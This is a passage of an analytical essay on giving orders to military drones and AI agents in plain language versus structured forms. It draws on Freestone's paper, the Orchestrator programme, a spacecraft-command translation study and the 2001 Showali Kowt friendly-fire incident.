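| Defined tactical terms | Not fixed | Not fixed | Fix what counts as completing the task |
| Nine-line air request | Fixes a place, as precisely as the coordinates allow | Mostly avoided, except in added remarks | Leaves many to the crew's training |
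| Battle management language | Fixed by identifiers, if everyone has the same list | Fixed where each task has its own conditions | Left to the receiving system where a field is optional |
| Programming language | Fixed by stored values, which may be out of date | Fixed by grammar and brackets | Fixed by whoever wrote the functions |

Stricter formats take more work to build and maintain. Three US Army researchers writing for the Modern War Institute point out that a formal model of a military domain can give answers with certainty, but is laborious to develop and adapts badly when the relationships between things change. If an enemy starts using fishing boats to launch drones, somebody has to add a category to the form before a commander can order anyone to watch for those boats.

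### The Line Bravo order as a form

The form below is invented, but its fields follow the who, what, where, when and why of a battle management language, plus a few others that a drone would need.

| Field | What the order supplies | Who must supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Nothing | The commander, by naming the drones |
| Tasks | Hold position, conserve battery, wait | A programmer, by defining "conserve" |
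| Where | The present position | The commander or a programmer, by setting a height and radius |
| Start time | Nothing | The commander, or a rule that orders start on receipt |
| End condition for each task | "Further tasking", or a threat crossing Line Bravo | The commander, by choosing which tasks the threat ends |
| Position of Line Bravo | A name | The planners, by sending the current overlay |
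| What counts as a threat | One word | The commander or intelligence staff |
| Action after a crossing | Nothing | The commander |
| Action if the link fails | Nothing | The commander or a programmer |
| Why | Nothing | The commander |

The order leaves five of the ten fields empty and only partly fills the others. Over the radio it had sounded complete.

The row for end conditions is the most useful because it settles what "unless" applies to. If the form has a separate box for each task, the commander has to write "threat crosses Line Bravo" in one, two or three of them, which reduces the order's twelve readings to four. More boxes could settle whether the drone must act after a crossing and whether it must hold again once the threat withdraws.

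A worse form might have a single box marked "exceptions". The commander could copy the whole "unless" clause into it, and the ambiguity would remain. So the designer of the form determines which ambiguities a commander has to resolve and which go unnoticed.

Even a good form leaves some interpretation to be done during the mission. The commander might define a threat as "any armed vehicle", but the drone must still decide whether the long object in the back of a pickup is a rocket launcher or a drainpipe.

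### Freestone's case against plain language

Freestone's paper for the Australian Army Research Centre is the fullest recent argument that armed forces should not command agents in ordinary language. He treats communication as a way to control another's behaviour without force. Bees have little reason to mislead their sisters about where pollen is, while a threatened cat arches its back to look bigger. Human language evolved among people who both cooperated and competed, and Freestone argues that this is why it tolerates ambiguity. Language also relies on context, so speakers don't have to spell everything out.

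The psychologist Steven Pinker gives an example in which someone reads that Ralph is an elephant, that elephants live in Africa and that elephants have tusks. The reader concludes that Ralph lives in the same Africa as the other elephants but has his own tusks. The grammar doesn't show this difference, so the reader must already know something about continents and tusks. A programmer would have to specify the difference in a program.

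From the 1960s, many programmers hoped to make programming languages enough like English that anyone could use them. Freestone blames the project's failure on English's ambiguity and dependence on context. He also observes that beginners struggle to make explicit what a task involves and when it counts as done. They don't find the vocabulary of a programming language hard, since it may contain fewer than a hundred expressions. A commander with a strict order template would need the same skill at spelling out tasks.

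In Python, a plus sign adds numbers but joins pieces of text, and the language's rules determine which it does. Freestone therefore exaggerates when he writes that each symbol in a programming language has only one meaning. He is more careful when he explains that a program can be explicit because earlier programming has specified the necessary implications "somewhere in the stack", meaning the layers of software beneath it. A program executes without interpreting only because people chose those definitions in advance.

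He recommends that armies use structured prompts where practical and require agents to give a back-brief, in which the agent restates in its own words what it understands the user to want. He would restrict agents to low-stakes work, such as summarising and translating documents, and keep them away from command systems. He counts even "moderate" consequences as high stakes, so this restriction would exclude a drone watching Line Bravo.

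One format he suggests, CO-STAR, would not help much with drones. Its headings are context, objective, style, tone, audience and response, which suit a request for a written report. An officer could fill in all six without saying which threat matters or what the drone should do about it.

Freestone's paper has a 2026 copyright date, but its description of agents quickly became outdated. He writes that agents have come nowhere near the reliability that consumers need, and lists an "inability to resolve ambiguities" among their faults. The real sessions that Lim and Neo collected show that programmers were giving agents whole jobs by late 2026. Even GPT-4, a much older model, nearly always chose the reading people preferred in Kamath and colleagues' test of scope. Current models still overlook other readings, and agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, so his caution has some support.

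Armed forces are already using AI models, although there is no agreement on this. According to an essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the United States used a commercial AI model on classified networks during the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. This shows strong demand for these systems among commanders, but it doesn't show whether the systems are reliable.

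Freestone's main claim does not depend on the state of the technology, because he holds that "while the models will improve, the medium (NL) will not", where NL stands for natural language. That seems right, since the words "hold position" will not specify an altitude however good the model is. But people might still be able to command an agent reliably in plain language, because a better model might fill in what an order leaves out as the commander wanted nearly every time.

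Freestone adds that people have reasons to be trustworthy that machines lack, such as guilt and the fear of punishment. This is a good argument for keeping a human responsible for an agent's actions, but it is less relevant to misunderstandings. Lord Lucan had every incentive to attack the right guns at Balaclava, yet he misunderstood his order and sent the Light Brigade against the wrong ones.

### Why the Orchestrator programme wants plain language

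The Orchestrator programme responds to the opposite concern, that formal commands are too slow and too hard to learn. Breaking Defense explains that most people talk faster than they type, especially under stress, and that soldiers in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. The Pentagon also wants any service member to be able to direct a group of drones without special training. Requiring soldiers to fill in a ten-field form by hand would defeat both aims.

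Strachan argues in *Team Players*, an article in a maritime trade magazine, that as fleets of autonomous vehicles grow, the limit becomes how much a human can think about at once. An operator who had to complete the Line Bravo form separately for 20 drones would fill in 200 fields. Software could copy most of them from one drone to the next, but only on the assumption that all the drones should do the same thing.

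Strachan opens his article with an invented scene that suggests a possible compromise. A watch officer tells a group of underwater vehicles, "Bravo Pod: Contact XRAY. Interrogate and report." The order is spoken, but it follows a fixed pattern of addressee, object and action, which people can learn and software can easily check. But it doesn't specify how close the vehicles may go or whether they may turn on their lights. In the story, they use active sonar and powerful lamps, both of which would reveal their presence.

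The programme's own examples are less regular. Strachan quotes one: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure". The distance would go straight into a field. "That vessel" would have to become a track number, the label a system gives a moving object it is following. If the drone can't stay at 20 kilometres without exposing itself to radar, somebody also has to decide which instruction takes priority.

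### Who fills in the form

A commander starts with an intention or a sentence, and someone or something has to turn it into a completed form. If the commander fills in the form, the commander chooses the track number and decides whether distance matters more than staying hidden. A person then interprets the order instead of the agent, which may well be an improvement, since the person knows the order's purpose. But the commander again needs the training and the screen that the Orchestrator was supposed to make unnecessary.

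If a language model fills in the form, interpretation happens when the model translates the order into the form's fields. In Freestone's civilian example, someone asks an agent for a flight to Melbourne "next Wednesday, some time around 7". The booking system requires a date and a time, so the agent has to decide whether "next Wednesday" is this week's or next week's, whether 7 means morning or evening, and how far from 7 is too far. The booking system then receives an exact date, with no sign that the agent might have guessed it.

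Strachan makes the same complaint about military use, writing that robots need precise tasks but language models "tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions". It therefore matters whether a model can be made to leave a field empty when the order doesn't supply a value.

### A translator that leaves blanks

*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans the movements of a spacecraft inspecting another one at close range. A language model turns the operator's command into a template with fields for manoeuvres, durations, total flight time, positions, preferences and strict limits. The model fills in the first four only where the command directly supports a value, and otherwise marks them as unspecified. Other software then completes the template without changing anything the operator specified.

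In one example, the operator told the spacecraft to drift towards the target, stay near it for one orbit and then withdraw ahead of it, all within five orbits. The model wrote "1" for the duration of the middle stage and left the other two blank. The planning software set the approach to 2.5 orbits and the withdrawal to 1.5. It initially set the final position about 175 metres ahead of the target, and a later program, which minimises fuel, moved this to 100 metres.

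The blanks therefore show what the operator left out. The planner fills them using rules that engineers wrote, rather than returning them to the operator. Even in this small case study, it had 49,350 combinations of manoeuvres and timings to choose from before it considered exact positions.

By contrast, the system gives preferences and strict limits default values straight away if the command doesn't mention them. In the example, the spacecraft had to stay at least 30 metres from the target, a limit the operator had never mentioned. Because the system had already filled in that value, an operator who checked the template for blanks would not find one there.

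To test the translation, Takubo and colleagues wrote 300 completed templates and used fixed sentence patterns to turn each into a command. A translator succeeded if it recovered the original template exactly, including the blanks. They compared three language models with a set of handwritten rules that looked for known phrases. The table gives the share of templates each recovered.

| Translator | Commands used in development | New commands, familiar wording | New commands, terse radio style |
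|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75% | 78% | 70% |
| Ministral3-8B | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Handwritten rules | 92% | 92% | 57% |

The handwritten rules come closest here to literal reading, since they match words to fields without any wider knowledge. They did better than both small models when operators used the expected phrases, but much worse when operators gave the same instructions in a clipped radio style. Soldiers using such a system would need to learn its phrases, which amount to a small programming language.

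A valid template can also be the wrong one. With the handwritten rules, the whole system produced a workable flight path for 85 per cent of radio-style commands, but the path satisfied the original template for only 60 per cent of all commands. In the other 25 per cent, the spacecraft would have flown safely and efficiently while doing something the operator hadn't ordered.

Software that checked Qwen's templates caught some of these errors, and when it returned the faulty templates for correction, exact matches on the development commands rose from 75 to 88 per cent. Further rounds brought no improvement, because most of the remaining errors were valid in form but wrong in meaning. The formula that let Fushimi and colleagues' robot enter area A on its way to B was also valid in form.

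The 98 per cent is an excellent result, but the test was easier than a real mission in one respect, because every command came from a completed template and so had exactly one correct translation. A commander who says "hold position" may not have thought about altitude. In Stoyanchev and colleagues' household experiment, where people typed their own commands, gpt-5-mini did much worse. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but that result is a warning for anyone who plans to let soldiers give orders in their own words.

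### A correct request for the wrong place

On 5 December 2001, an American air controller in Afghanistan sent a B-52 crew a target position that was in exactly the format they needed but was actually his own.

He was with US special forces and Afghan fighters at Showali Kowt, a village about ten miles from Kandahar. They were escorting Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader later that day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, Taliban fighters remained on ridges across the river, and an American commander called for air strikes to clear them.

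Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, reported what happened next, citing a senior defence official. The controller had just used a GPS receiver to work out the Taliban position in degrees, minutes and seconds for a Navy F/A-18. The B-52 crew needed decimal degrees, so he did a second calculation and recorded the result. Then the receiver's battery died. After he changed it, the receiver came back on showing its own location, as its makers had programmed it to do. He didn't realise this and passed those coordinates to the bomber.

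The 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb killed three American soldiers. Loeb reported that it also killed five Afghans, as did the Pentagon's first statement, which *Defense Department Report, December 5* summarises. The Los Angeles Times later put the Afghan death toll at about 25, based partly on interviews with Karzai's brother and a bodyguard. Flying glass injured Karzai. Both newspapers relied on unnamed officials for their accounts of the cause, and US Central Command had not finished its review when Loeb wrote.

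If their account is right, the request had no empty target field or ambiguous word, and the bomb hit the requested position. The mistake came from a default in the receiver, which displayed a valid position when it no longer had the one the controller wanted. A blank screen would have been much safer, because the controller would have had to enter the target again.

The required format may also have contributed, since the battery died during the extra work of preparing decimal degrees. Conversion can also introduce errors. A latitude of 31 degrees, 40 minutes and 30 seconds is 31.675 in decimal degrees. Someone who typed 31.4030 instead would have entered a valid latitude about 30 kilometres away.

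The official Loeb cited called the mistake understandable under stress and blamed poor training, because soldiers needed to know that the receiver "defaults to his own location". Commanders of language-model agents would likewise need to know the defaults of every tool their agents use. If a drone's map software returns the drone's own position when a search fails, the agent could enter that position in a target field without breaking any of the format's rules.

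### Readback, back-brief and what a form makes visible

Military radio users guard against errors with readback, in which the receiver repeats the message word for word. This catches a misheard digit, but readback alone could not have caught the mistake at Showali Kowt. The crew would have repeated the same wrong coordinates, and the controller would have seen that they matched his screen.

A back-brief might have done better. If the crew had looked up the position and described it as a hilltop on the near side of the river, beside a clinic, the controller would probably have stopped them. Software could also have compared the target with the known positions of friendly troops. A template makes this check easy because the target is always in the same field, whereas with a spoken order the program must first work out which words refer to the target.

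Templates have other benefits that don't require anyone to be perfectly literal. A form that requires a height, a radius and a camera setting cuts the 88 tool calls counted earlier for "hold position" to one. If the commander leaves the radius empty, a program can detect this with certainty and refuse to send the order, while a language model has to notice that a sentence omits the radius. If the software also logs the completed form and the source of each value, an investigator can see whether a wrong altitude came from the commander, the model or a default.

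A back-brief works well with a form because the agent can describe the completed fields in ordinary language. Freestone prefers back-briefs to very rigid prompts in many circumstances, though he warns that they take time and can't guarantee that the agent will do what it has described. For the Line Bravo order, a readback would repeat the ambiguous "unless", while a back-brief might be: "Drones 3 and 4 will circle here at 120 metres. If an armed vehicle crosses Line Bravo, they will follow it." A commander who wanted the drones to stay there could quickly correct that, but might not notice that it omits what they will do if the vehicle turns round.
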